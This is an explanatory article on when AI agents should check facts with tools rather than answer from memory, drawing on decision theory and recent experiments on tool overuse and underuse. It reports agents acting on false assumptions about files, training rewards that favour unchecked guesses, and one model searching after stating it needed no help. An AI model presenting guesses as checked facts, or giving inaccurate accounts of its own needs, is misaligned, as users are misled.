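# When an AI agent should check a fact before stating it

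## Answering from memory or looking first

AI agents are language models that can also take actions, such as opening files, running commands, querying databases and searching the web. For many of the facts they tell users, they can either answer from memory or take an action to find out. Answering from memory means relying on what the model learned in training or on what is usual in similar cases.

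Suppose a developer asks a coding agent which port a web service listens on (a port is the number that other programs use to reach a service on a machine). Such services usually use 8080, and the agent could check by reading the configuration file. If it replies "8080" without opening the file, it will probably be right. But if somebody has changed this project's port to 9090, the answer will be wrong, and the reply will look the same as if the agent had checked.

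### Agents, tool calls and what they spend

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a common short definition of agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*: "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes this loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To read the configuration file, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and the file's path. The program around the model, often called the harness, reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then makes another call or answers. Unless the developer forces a call, the model chooses on each turn whether to call a tool.

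A lookup is any action an agent takes to learn a fact rather than to change something. Lookups cost little money. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and estimates 10 kilobytes of web page at about 2,500 tokens, so reading a configuration file of that size costs about a cent. The extra round trip can easily cost more than the file. If the conversation already holds 100,000 tokens, the model has to process them all again, which costs two cents at the discounted rate for cached text and forty cents at the full rate. A web search adds a fee of one cent, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact.

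The user also waits longer, and the result takes up room in the context window, the text the model can take in at once. Models recall information less accurately as the window fills, which is why Anthropic's engineers write of an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. How much this matters depends on the window's size. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran agents with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One large documentation page, at about 25,000 tokens, would take up most of the smallest window. Current Claude models accept a million tokens, so a single file makes little difference, though regularly reading forty might matter.

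Some lookups also have side effects. Fan and colleagues mark each tool in their harness as read-only or not. Reading a file or searching its text doesn't change the project, while a shell command can do almost anything. The agent in the port example could start the service and see which port it opens. Unlike reading the file, this would account for any setting given at launch that overrides the file, but the service might also write to a database or conflict with a copy that is already running.

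### Three sorts of checkable fact

A fact is checkable if the agent could settle it with an action available to it now. How far the agent can trust its memory depends on the kind of fact, and small changes to the port question give examples of all three kinds.

Some facts are settled. Apache Tomcat's default port, 8080, has been in print for decades, and a model has very likely learned it. Other facts change with time, such as whether the newest release of a framework still uses the same default port. Because training ended on some date, the model may remember an answer that is now out of date. The port a particular service listens on is part of the environment state, which is the current state of the files, databases or accounts that the agent works with. Training cannot have included it, so the model knows only what such files usually contain.

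Anthropic's account of when Claude searches the web draws a similar line. Claude searches for what is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly from stable knowledge, including "coding concepts". The trouble with the port is that a question about environment state can sound just like a question about a coding concept. (The line is not always easy to keep to, even on paper. The sample response in the same documentation shows a search for the birth date of Claude Shannon, who died in 2001. It is there to illustrate a data format, but at Opus 5.5 prices it would have cost about five cents.)

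An obscure settled fact and a piece of environment state can both be missing from a model's memory. The model may have little to offer when asked for a minor poet's birthplace, but it has a fluent, plausible answer ready when asked for the port. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents act on false assumptions of this kind. They examined 4,398 recorded runs and confirmed 9,595 tool calls that presupposed something untrue. More than 85% of those calls involved false assumptions about files, paths, or the names of Python modules and their contents. In one example, the agent tried to import `textual.src` when the folders were laid out as `src/textual`.

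At least one such call appeared in 43.9% of the runs. That probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the sample has more than four failed runs for every successful one. Failed runs were more likely to contain such calls (46.6% against 32.3%), but they were also nearly twice as long. As a share of all calls, the rates were closer, at about 8% in failed runs and 6% in successful ones. The study is therefore good evidence that agents often assume things about their surroundings, but weaker evidence that those assumptions caused the runs to fail.

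### What the agent can do

Besides guessing and looking, the agent has three other options. It can answer and say that the answer is unchecked: "Probably 8080, the usual default, but I haven't opened the configuration." This takes almost no effort and lets the user, who may already have the file open, decide whether to check. It can also ask the user. Asking which port the service uses would be absurd here, but if testing and production have separate files, it is sensible to ask which one the user means, because no file can settle that. Or it can abstain by saying that it does not know, which is right when the file is missing or the agent lacks permission to read it, but not much use when the agent could easily read the file.

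Model developers give differing advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers an instruction for coding agents: "Never speculate about code you have not opened." The instruction makes an exception when the agent is certain of the correct answer, which is a large exception because a model may be very confident about a common default. A stricter text, which Anthropic recommends for agents that handle payments or customer records, allows the agent to report a check as done only if a tool result in the same session showed it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* leans towards continuing the work. Its sample prompts tell the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, and to stop for the user in a few cases, such as when it is blocked or about to do something irreversible. By that standard, the agent may put 8080 into a draft script with a note, but should not change a production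 firewall on the same basis.

A lookup can rest on a guess. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude might call the weather tool for New York instead of asking where the user is. The tool would return a real reading, but possibly for the wrong city. An agent that opens the wrong configuration file makes the same kind of mistake, and its answer will look better supported than a plain guess.

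### The two errors and who pays for them

An agent misses a lookup when it states or acts on a fact without a check that was worth the effort, and a lookup is unneeded when the check was not worth the effort. In papers, these are called tool underuse and tool overuse, and overuse of a search engine is also called over-searching. Both definitions depend on what the agent knew when it decided whether to check. An agent that guesses 8080 without opening the file may have missed a lookup even if the guess is correct, and opening the file may have been worthwhile even if it only confirms the guess. Decision theorists call the expected gain from looking first the value of information, and a check is worth making when that gain exceeds the effort it takes.

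Missed lookups and unneeded ones affect different people. When the agent wrongly says that a service uses port 8080, the developer copies the number into another program's settings and spends twenty minutes trying to connect, or a colleague's monitoring reports a healthy service as down. Whoever pays for the tokens has saved about a cent. An unneeded lookup adds to the bill, makes the user wait, and leaves less room in the context window for the rest of the task. An operator who watches only the bill will therefore notice unneeded lookups but hear about missed ones later from other people.

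Some missed lookups are discovered at once because the environment returns an error. In the cases where Shan and colleagues could trace a recovery, the agent needed a median of 3 steps to get back on course and a median of 22,400 tokens, about nine times the size of the configuration file above. But an answer given in conversation triggers no error message, so the wrong port can stay in somebody's notes for weeks.

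Models sometimes call tools they don't need and sometimes answer from memory when they should check. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a small model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, including questions like the capital of France. Instructions meant to prevent one error can cause the other. Anthropic now advises developers to delete lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" from older prompts, because they make newer models call tools too often.

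### Calibration

To know when to look something up, an agent needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, an agent that says it is "90% sure" on a hundred questions is calibrated at that level if it gets 90 right. If it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 points and will skip lookups it should have made.

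A well-calibrated agent may still not know which answers to check. Suppose 70 of 100 projects use port 8080, and an agent answers "8080, 70% sure" for every project. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. If it may open the files for only 50 projects, it has to choose them at random, and on average it corrects 15 errors.

A second agent notices whether each project looks like an untouched template. For the 50 that do, it says "96% sure" and is right 48 times. For the other 50, it says "44% sure" and is right 22 times. It is also calibrated and also gets 70 right from memory. But if it opens the 50 files where its confidence is low, it corrects 28 errors and leaves 2. The agents differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters at least as much as calibration for deciding what to look up.

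### How training enters into it

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, called the reward, reflects only what someone chose to measure. Under an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, a correct guess of "8080" gets the same reward as a checked answer. If developers add a call penalty, which reduces the reward for each lookup, the guess gets a higher reward. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that poorly designed objectives can lead to overuse or underuse of tools, and treats the boundary between what a model can reliably answer and what it must verify as something the agent has to learn.

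### Before 2025

The question is older than agents, and the early studies used models several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues described retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant text and the model uses it to answer. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, the loop of reasoning, action and observation that many coding agents still follow. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, studied when retrieval helps. They built PopQA, about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time without retrieval, hardly better than a far smaller model at 16%. Retrieval corrected wrong answers on 17% of all questions but made right answers wrong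 on 10%, mostly when the retrieved passage lacked the answer. So they retrieved only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, and the best version of this rule scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated every question alike. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the model itself to choose which tools to call, when, and with what arguments.

The popularity rule was sensible for settled facts about people and places, where fame is a fair guide to what a model has memorised. It would lead to the wrong decision about the port, because web frameworks and their defaults are among the most discussed subjects in programming. An agent following the rule would treat the question as popular and not open the file.

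## What a lookup is worth in theory

Whether the agent in the port example should open the configuration file depends on four numbers: the chance p_mem that its answer from memory is right, the chance p_look that its answer will be right after a lookup, the cost L of a wrong answer, and the cost c of looking. L and c are in the same unit, such as cents.

An agent that answers from memory can expect its errors to cost (1 − p_mem) × L. If it looks first, it can expect them to cost (1 − p_look) × L, but it also pays c. Looking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p_look) × L + c is less than (1 − p_mem) × L, which rearranges to:

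(p_look − p_mem) × L > c

The left side is the value of information in this simple case. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after reading the file. Reading the file doesn't guarantee a right answer because a setting given at launch sometimes overrides it. A lookup is then worthwhile if 0.15 × L exceeds c, which means an error must cost more than about 6.7 times as much as a lookup. If a wrong port wastes twenty minutes of a developer's time, worth $20, and reading the file costs one cent, the lookup is worth $3, or 300 times its cost.

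The difference p_look − p_mem is the share of answers that the lookup corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. In the retrieval study by Mallen and colleagues, the answers that retrieval made wrong cut the gain from retrieving every time to 7 points. The whole gain comes from cases where the lookup changes the answer, though the agent can't tell beforehand which cases those are. *The Value of Knowledge* gives the general version of this point, that information has a positive expected value only if it might affect the decision.

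### When the agent misjudges its memory

The agent has to use its own estimates of these numbers. Suppose it is right 80% of the time from memory but believes it is right 95% of the time, the same as after a lookup. It then calculates the gain from a lookup as (0.95 − 0.95) × L = 0, so it never looks anything up, however much an error would cost. Each time it skips a lookup, it loses an average of 0.15 × L, minus the cost of the lookup.

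Telling this agent that the stakes are high won't help, because that only raises L, and L is multiplied by zero. A slightly less confident agent, which gives its memory a 94% chance of being right, will look the fact up once an error is 100 times as bad as a lookup, still far above the correct threshold of 6.7.

An agent can also underrate its memory. If its memory is right 80% of the time but it estimates 50%, it looks facts up whenever the loss from an error (L) is more than about 2.2 times the burden of a lookup (c). Lookups are unneeded when that ratio is between 2.2 and 6.7. As long as looking doesn't make the agent's answers worse, each unneeded lookup wastes at most c, whereas the loss from skipping a needed lookup has no such limit because it grows with L.

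### Discounting the reward instead

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reduces the reward for a right answer if the agent looked something up first. A right answer earns 1 without retrieval and γ after one retrieval, where γ is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing. The agent should therefore look when γ × p_look is at least p_mem.

With the same 0.95 and 0.8, the agent should look the fact up if γ is above about 0.84 and answer from memory if it is below. Looking is worth 0.855 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.76 when γ is 0.8.

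This version is convenient for experiments, but it has no L. A wrong port in a scratch note and a wrong port in a production firewall both earn zero, and the only way to represent the difference is to move γ closer to 1 for the firewall. Abstaining also earns zero, so the agent might as well guess. (A call penalty in training subtracts a fixed amount per lookup and so works more like c.)

### Abstaining, or answering with a warning

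In practice a wrong answer is usually worse than no answer, so the agent should also consider abstaining or answering with a warning. Suppose an error without a warning carries a loss of 100 units, and abstaining carries a loss of 10 because the user has to find the answer elsewhere. A warning adds a loss of 2 for the extra reading but reduces the loss from an error to 30. The agent is still right 95% of the time after a lookup. The table gives the expected loss for each option in three situations.

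| Option | Memory right 80%, lookup costs 1 | Memory right 80%, lookup costs 6 | Memory right 50%, lookup costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly from memory | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Answer from memory with a warning | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Abstain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Look, then answer | 6 | 11 | 11 |

Looking the fact up is best in the first situation, answering with a warning in the second, and abstaining in the third. A plain answer is best only when the agent's memory is very reliable. When memory is right 98% of the time, a plain answer has an expected loss of 2, compared with 2.6 for an answer with a warning, so an agent that hedges everything wastes its readers' time.

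The extra options also lower the value of a lookup. A lookup reduces the loss by 15 units compared with a plain guess, but by only 3 compared with an answer that carries a warning, before counting the burden of the lookup itself. An agent that can warn its users should therefore look somewhat less often than the basic rule suggests, provided that they heed the warnings. If the user copies the number regardless, the loss from an answer with a warning is 22, which makes it the worst choice in the first two situations.

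A lookup is also worth less when a mistake is easy to correct. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that can either ask what an ambiguous request means or act on their best interpretation. Where the user could easily correct a wrong action, asking first often gained nothing by their method's estimate. Similarly, looking up a port number often gains nothing if a wrong one would produce a "connection refused" message seconds later, while the agent can still fix it.

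### What Howard, Good and Weitzman showed

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value theory is the usual reference for the value of perfect information, which is the worth of learning the truth for certain before deciding. In the port example, certainty would raise the chance of being right from 80% to 100%, so it is worth 0.2 × L, or $4 if an error costs $20. No real lookup that answers the same question can be worth more, so an agent can rule out a $5 lookup without knowing how reliable it is. But it does need to know the possible answers, how likely each one is and what a mistake would cost.

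I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967 answered a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should collect more evidence before deciding. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, state the result as follows: a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing what to do. (Good was not the first to prove it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Frank Ramsey had it too but never published it.)

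The proof is short. Imagine 100 projects, of which 80 use port 8080 and 20 use 9090. An agent that can't look has to give the same answer for all of them, and the best it can do is 80 right. An agent that reads the files can choose one answer for the projects whose file shows 8080 and another for the rest. It could still answer "8080" in both groups and get 80 right, so choosing separately can't do worse. In symbols, where e is what the agent might observe, a is an act and U is its utility:

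Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The sum is over the possible observations, and each maximum is over the available acts. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the agent sees.

The theorem assumes that the observation uses no money, time or other resources and doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities. The observation also must not affect the events on which the acts' outcomes depend, so starting a service to see which port it opens may not qualify. Finally, the agent must choose the act with the highest expected utility and update its beliefs by conditionalization, which means giving new evidence exactly the weight that its earlier probabilities implied.

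A language model may not weigh a search result correctly against what it remembers. Suppose a search finds the right port 70% of the time, independently of what the model remembers, and the model is right 80% of the time from memory. Memory is right and the search wrong in 24% of cases, while the search is right and memory wrong in 14%. An ideal reasoner would therefore keep its own answer when the two conflict and still be right 80% of the time, losing only the time and compute spent on the search. A model that copies whatever it reads would be right only 70% of the time. Good's theorem doesn't cover that model, and experiments have found cases in which lookups lower accuracy.

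Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for an agent without such faults. They imagine an unmarked clock whose one hand can point in any of 60 directions. A viewer can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. The viewer can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before the viewer looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the viewer can foresee that looking will cost 60 cents.

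On Ahmed and Salow's account, the viewer can't work backwards from this because they don't know exactly which three positions the glance has left open. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute this description. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The proof is valid, so the dispute is over its assumptions. The clock problem probably matters little for an agent that reads text files, because it can quote the line it found. An agent that estimates a value from a screenshot of a chart is more like the viewer.

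Good's theorem addresses whether to look, but not where to look first or when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves both of those problems for a searcher called Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and has its own opening fee and waiting time. Pandora may open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

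In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two production processes, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 0.2 probability of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. But the company should develop omega first, which has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because it can then develop alpha only if omega fails.

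Weitzman's general solution gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box. In the example, the reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

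When every box might hold the same prize, the rule simplifies to looking first where the chance of success per unit of cost is highest. Weitzman notes that this is also the known way to find a lost object. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the port is set in a configuration file that costs a cent to read, and a 30% chance that it is set in a launch script that costs a fifth of a cent. The agent should read the script first, even though the port is more likely to be set in the file.

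Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others, and warns that his rule "does not readily generalize". He also assumes that Pandora can't take a box without opening it, which fits agents badly because an agent that answers from memory is taking an unopened box. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, allows the searcher to take an unopened box and finds that both the best order and the best stopping point can change.

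Ding and colleagues use a puzzle of this type, in which one of several boxes holds a prize and each check multiplies the final reward by γ. With two boxes, a single check reveals where the prize is, so the agent should guess without checking only if the probability that its favourite box is right exceeds γ. They give the same threshold for any number of boxes, but it fails with three. If all three are equally likely and γ is 0.4, the agent should check according to the threshold. However, guessing at once earns 0.33 on average, while checking one box and then choosing earns 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27.

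### Estimating the cost

An agent has to estimate c before it looks. For a file this is fairly easy, because a directory listing usually shows the size. The length of a search result is harder to predict, and so is the number of searches a question will need. Weitzman shows that the average c is good enough if c varies independently of everything else, but it often doesn't. A fact that is hard to find tends to need more searches and is also less likely to turn up at all, so an agent that uses the average will overestimate how worthwhile it is to look up obscure facts.

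The result of a lookup can also go out of date. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, points out that someone who goes back to see whether the stove is off is, strictly speaking, asking a new question each time, whether it is off now. Suppose there is a 1% chance per day that somebody changes the port, an error costs $20, and a lookup costs one cent. A second lookup is worth its cost once the chance that the port has changed exceeds 0.05%, which takes a little over an hour. The agent should check again sooner if it has just edited the file or a colleague has deployed a new version.

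To apply such a rule, an agent needs to know when and where it learned each fact. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the source and time of each observation for a related reason. In one example, an agent has a plan for two projects and a joint release, and a stored audit receipt later becomes invalid. Continuing with the old plan gives an expected loss of a quarter, on a scale where getting every part wrong is 1. Correcting only the receipt brings the loss to zero. Starting over also fixes the receipt, but it repeats finished work and adds a loss of an eighth. So when a single fact goes stale, the agent should look up only that fact again.

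A single lookup can also serve many later claims. The configuration file holds the port, but probably also the host name, the timeout and the database address. Suppose an error about any of these wastes twice as much time as a lookup takes, and that reading the file raises the chance of being right by 15 percentage points for each claim. Reading it then saves, on average, 0.3 of a lookup's time if the agent makes one claim, which isn't enough to justify the lookup, but three lookups' time if it makes ten. An agent that considers each claim separately will decide against reading the file all ten times, and will do worse than if it had read it once at the start. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about building an agent's memory, where the effort of building it is spread over many uses.

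### Where the calculation falls short

The basic rule values a lookup as if the agent will answer immediately afterwards. This goes wrong when several checks are useful only in combination. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, for example, an agent loading a data file must get three things right: the column separator, the quotation mark and the number of header rows to skip. The best guess from the file's name is right about two-thirds of the time for each.

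Suppose the three are independent, the agent has one attempt, and each check deducts 0.2 of the value of success from the payoff. (Ding and colleagues discount the reward instead.) Without checks, the chance of success is 8/27, or about 0.30. One check raises it to 0.44, a gain of 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 deducted. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore check nothing. But all three checks together raise the chance to 1, a gain of 0.70, which is more than the 0.60 deducted.

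*Selecting Computations (2012)* studies the same problem for steps of thinking, each of which has a cost and may change the final choice. A policy that considers only one more step tends to "stop too early", because it often takes more than one step to change the choice. But whenever that policy continues, the best policy does too, so in that model it is safe to do a lookup if a one-step calculation favours it. On average, the best policy takes no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. That limit is three checks in the data-file example, but it is 400 for a $4 question with one-cent lookups, which is too high to be much of a constraint.

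*Learning to select computations (2017)* uses a step's one-step value and the value of perfect information to learn a good policy, since the step's true value should lie between them. For the first check on the data file, those limits are 0.15 and 0.70. The check is worth making only if its value exceeds 0.2, which falls between the limits, so the agent has to estimate where in the range the true value lies.

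Deliberating about whether to look also takes effort. If a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, then 500 tokens of deliberation cost as much as reading a 2,500-token configuration file. Deciding how long to deliberate takes effort too, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on. The agent therefore has to use a quick approximation at some point.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built such an approximation into a program that plays the board game Othello. The program estimates the value of each possible search step as if it were the last, then takes the step with the highest estimate. Russell and Wefald show that this assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, their program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined far fewer of them. A crude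 estimate of what a step is worth can evidently be good enough. Longer deliberation doesn't necessarily help. The ordinary reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up.

A harder problem is that an agent can't account for possibilities it hasn't imagined. It may calculate the value of reading the file from two possibilities, 8080 and some other number. But the file might show that the service no longer uses a port at all, or that the project contains two services with similar names. The calculation leaves out both of these, so they add nothing to its estimate of the value of looking. Ahmed and Salow mention work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who lists "failures of imagination" among the reasons why Good's theorem can fail. The false assumptions about files and paths that Shan and colleagues found in coding agents'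 runs may often be of this type. An agent that imports `textual.src` has probably overlooked the other folder layout, rather than considered it and judged it unlikely.

The omission can also make looking seem more valuable than it is. An agent may fail to imagine that a web page is out of date or that somebody has planted false text in it. But for files in the agent's own project, the unimagined possibilities are mostly things the file would reveal, so the calculated value is more likely to be too low.

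### Checking what one already knows

Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that a person can know a fact and still rationally double-check it. Other philosophers hold that checking a known fact makes no sense, since there is nothing left to find out.

In one of Woodard's examples, a student solves an equation, gets x = 15, and later puts 15 back into the equation to check, which makes the student more confident. In another, a research team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies, and looks for them again with an electron microscope. This makes the team's belief less vulnerable to the errors of a single method. Other benefits Woodard lists are certainty, stronger justification, knowing that one knows, and a belief that will better survive later evidence.

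Friedman makes the main argument on the other side, that a person who double-checks something shouldn't also count as knowing it. Friedman reasons that anyone inquiring into a question has suspended judgement on it, that nobody should suspend judgement on something and believe it at once, and that knowledge requires belief. Woodard denies that inquiring requires suspending judgement, because a person can believe something and still be open to finding that it is wrong. Woodard compares two students who know the answers in an exam, only one of whom has time to check. It would be odd if the student who checked lost that knowledge while checking and the other kept it.

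The basic rule gives the same answer as Woodard, but for a different reason, since it does not depend on whether the agent already knows the fact. Suppose an agent's memory is right 99% of the time, which many people would call knowing, and a lookup raises this to 99.9%. A one-cent lookup then pays whenever an error costs more than about $1.11. Friedman, too, expects doctors who know which arm to amputate to look at the chart first. *Inquiry* discusses similar cases from the philosopher Jessica Brown, which are awkward for any theory that lets people treat whatever they know as settled. But high stakes are a practical reason to check, and Woodard claims there are also reasons that concern knowledge itself.

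At least one of those reasons matters for agents. An agent that thinks its memory is 95% reliable when the true figure is 80% never looks anything up, so it never discovers the error. Checking a few of the answers it felt sure of would show how far it could trust that feeling. The basic rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the current answer. The benefit would be lost at the end of the session unless the agent kept a record or its developers used the results in training.

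Woodard sets aside cases where someone only goes through the motions of checking, as when a woman who is certain she bought cinema tickets looks up the confirmation to reassure a friend. Agents also have good reason to do this, since a tool result in the log lets other people see the evidence.

Friedman describes someone who looks at the stove dial again and again on the way out of the house, and notes that repeating the same test soon stops adding anything. The rule gives the same result, because after the first reading the agent's memory is as good as another reading would be. Checking again gains nothing until time passes or the agent finds a different kind of test, such as starting the service instead of reading its configuration.

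### Fixed rules against calculation

Many agents follow fixed habits instead of weighing whether each lookup is worthwhile. Ding and colleagues give the examples of SWE-agent, a coding agent that starts by reading through the codebase, and ChatGPT's Deep Research, which asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches. Both do this regardless of how much they already know about the task.

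The best argument for a rule such as "always read the file first" is that when lookups are cheap, there is little to gain from calculating whether to do one. If reading the file costs a cent and an error costs $20, skipping the file saves money only if the agent is right more than 1,999 times in 2,000. Hardly any agent can judge its own reliability that finely, and a developer would need thousands of cases to test whether it had. The calculation also depends on the agent's estimate of how reliable its memory is, which is most misleading when the agent is overconfident and most needs to look. A rule avoids that estimate and turns up surprises that the calculation would have left out. It is also easy to audit, since the log shows whether the agent opened the file. Anthropic's instruction never to speculate about unopened code comes close to such a rule, but it makes an exception for answers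 the agent is certain of, which again relies on the agent's estimate of its own reliability.

This argument depends on lookups taking little time, money or effort. A full run of a project's tests may take forty minutes, and a question to a colleague interrupts that person's work. If a lookup costs $5 and an error $20, a lookup is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points, and a rule that always requires one will waste a lot of money. A fixed rule can also fail to specify when to stop. The configuration file may refer to a second file, which refers to a third, and an agent following the rule "always read the file first" has no reason to leave any of them unread.

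Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide some evidence that a language model can do the calculation. In their method, the model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and scores the best action after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. The method looks one step ahead because exact planning would be intractable. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specially for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than always asking.

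That result supports calculation when a question takes up a person's time. It is weaker evidence for calculating before reading a file, because the simulating and scoring could easily cost more than a one-cent read. For cheap lookups, it makes more sense for a developer to do the calculation once for a whole class of facts and give the agent the answer as a rule. The developer might require the agent to read a configuration file before stating any value in it, but let the agent decide when the full test suite is worth the forty minutes it takes to run.

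## Experiments comparing answers with and without a lookup

When a model should look up a fact depends on how often it is right from memory and how often it is right after a lookup. Researchers can measure both by asking it the same questions without a lookup tool in one run and with a lookup required in another. In a third run, the model has the tool and decides whether to use it. Comparing the first two runs shows how a lookup changes the answer to each question, and the third run shows whether the model chose to look when it would have helped.

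The comparison has to go question by question, because a tool that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others leaves the average unchanged.

### Seven models, with and without search

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, used this design on seven models, two tools and six tasks. They say a model needs help with a question if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The tool's utility is the score with it minus the score without it, so it can be negative. Need limits utility, because a model that already has a perfect score has nothing to gain. Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

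The main task used 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations, almost half of which had no Wikipedia page. The prompt was "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]?" The search tool returned the title, snippet and link for up to five Google results, so the models worked from snippets rather than full pages. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct.

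In the table, "hindsight best" is the better of the first two scores for each name. The percentages show how often the model searched, or would have searched under the hindsight policy.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Model's own choice | Hindsight best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
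| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

(Another table in the same paper gives Mistral 172 searches and Llama 340, so the search rates for those two are doubtful.)

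The averages mislead because they hide how much search changed individual answers. Forced search raised the score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, by only 0.01. Picking the better of its two answers to each question in hindsight would have put it 0.09 above its score without search. So search must have added about 0.09 by improving some answers and taken away about 0.08 by making others worse.

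For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into a low band (up to 0.1), a high band (0.9 and above) and a middle band. Without search, 350 of the 500 answers were in the low or middle band and counted as needing help. Forced search moved 154 of these (44%) into a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 down. Of the 150 answers that were high without search, 48 (32%) fell.

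When GPT-OSS-120B could choose whether to search, it searched for 30% of the names and scored 0.72, less than when it searched every time. It chose quite well but searched too little. The searches it chose added about 0.37 each, compared with 0.15 each for forced searches. Searching for the remaining names would have taken 350 more searches and added 0.04 to the average, equivalent to turning 20 wholly false paragraphs into wholly true ones. At a cent per search, each paragraph corrected would cost about 18 cents before the cost of tokens, and most users would probably want the extra searches.

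The results varied a lot between tasks. On 314 short factual questions, forced search raised the six open models' scores by 0.25 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. On 500 questions from real users, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search, and 0.57 when it chose whether to search.

The other three tasks used a calculator, which always computes correctly what it is given. GPT-OSS-120B could square 11% of a set of very large numbers unaided and all of them with the calculator. But on word problems with large numbers, six of the seven models scored lower when forced to use the calculator. Llama 3.2's score fell from 0.18 to 0.02. On simpler multiplication, GPT-5.5 was right 99% of the time unaided and still used the calculator for 66% of the problems. Wu and colleagues treat calls like these as overuse, but the calculator was free, so the calls seem to have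 wasted only a few tokens and a little time.

The researchers also asked the models whether they needed help, without saying what tool was available. GPT-OSS-120B's replies mostly matched what it then did, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying that it needed no help. Small changes to the wording of the question changed the replies noticeably. For most models, a predictor trained on hidden states was more accurate than the replies about whether the model needed help.

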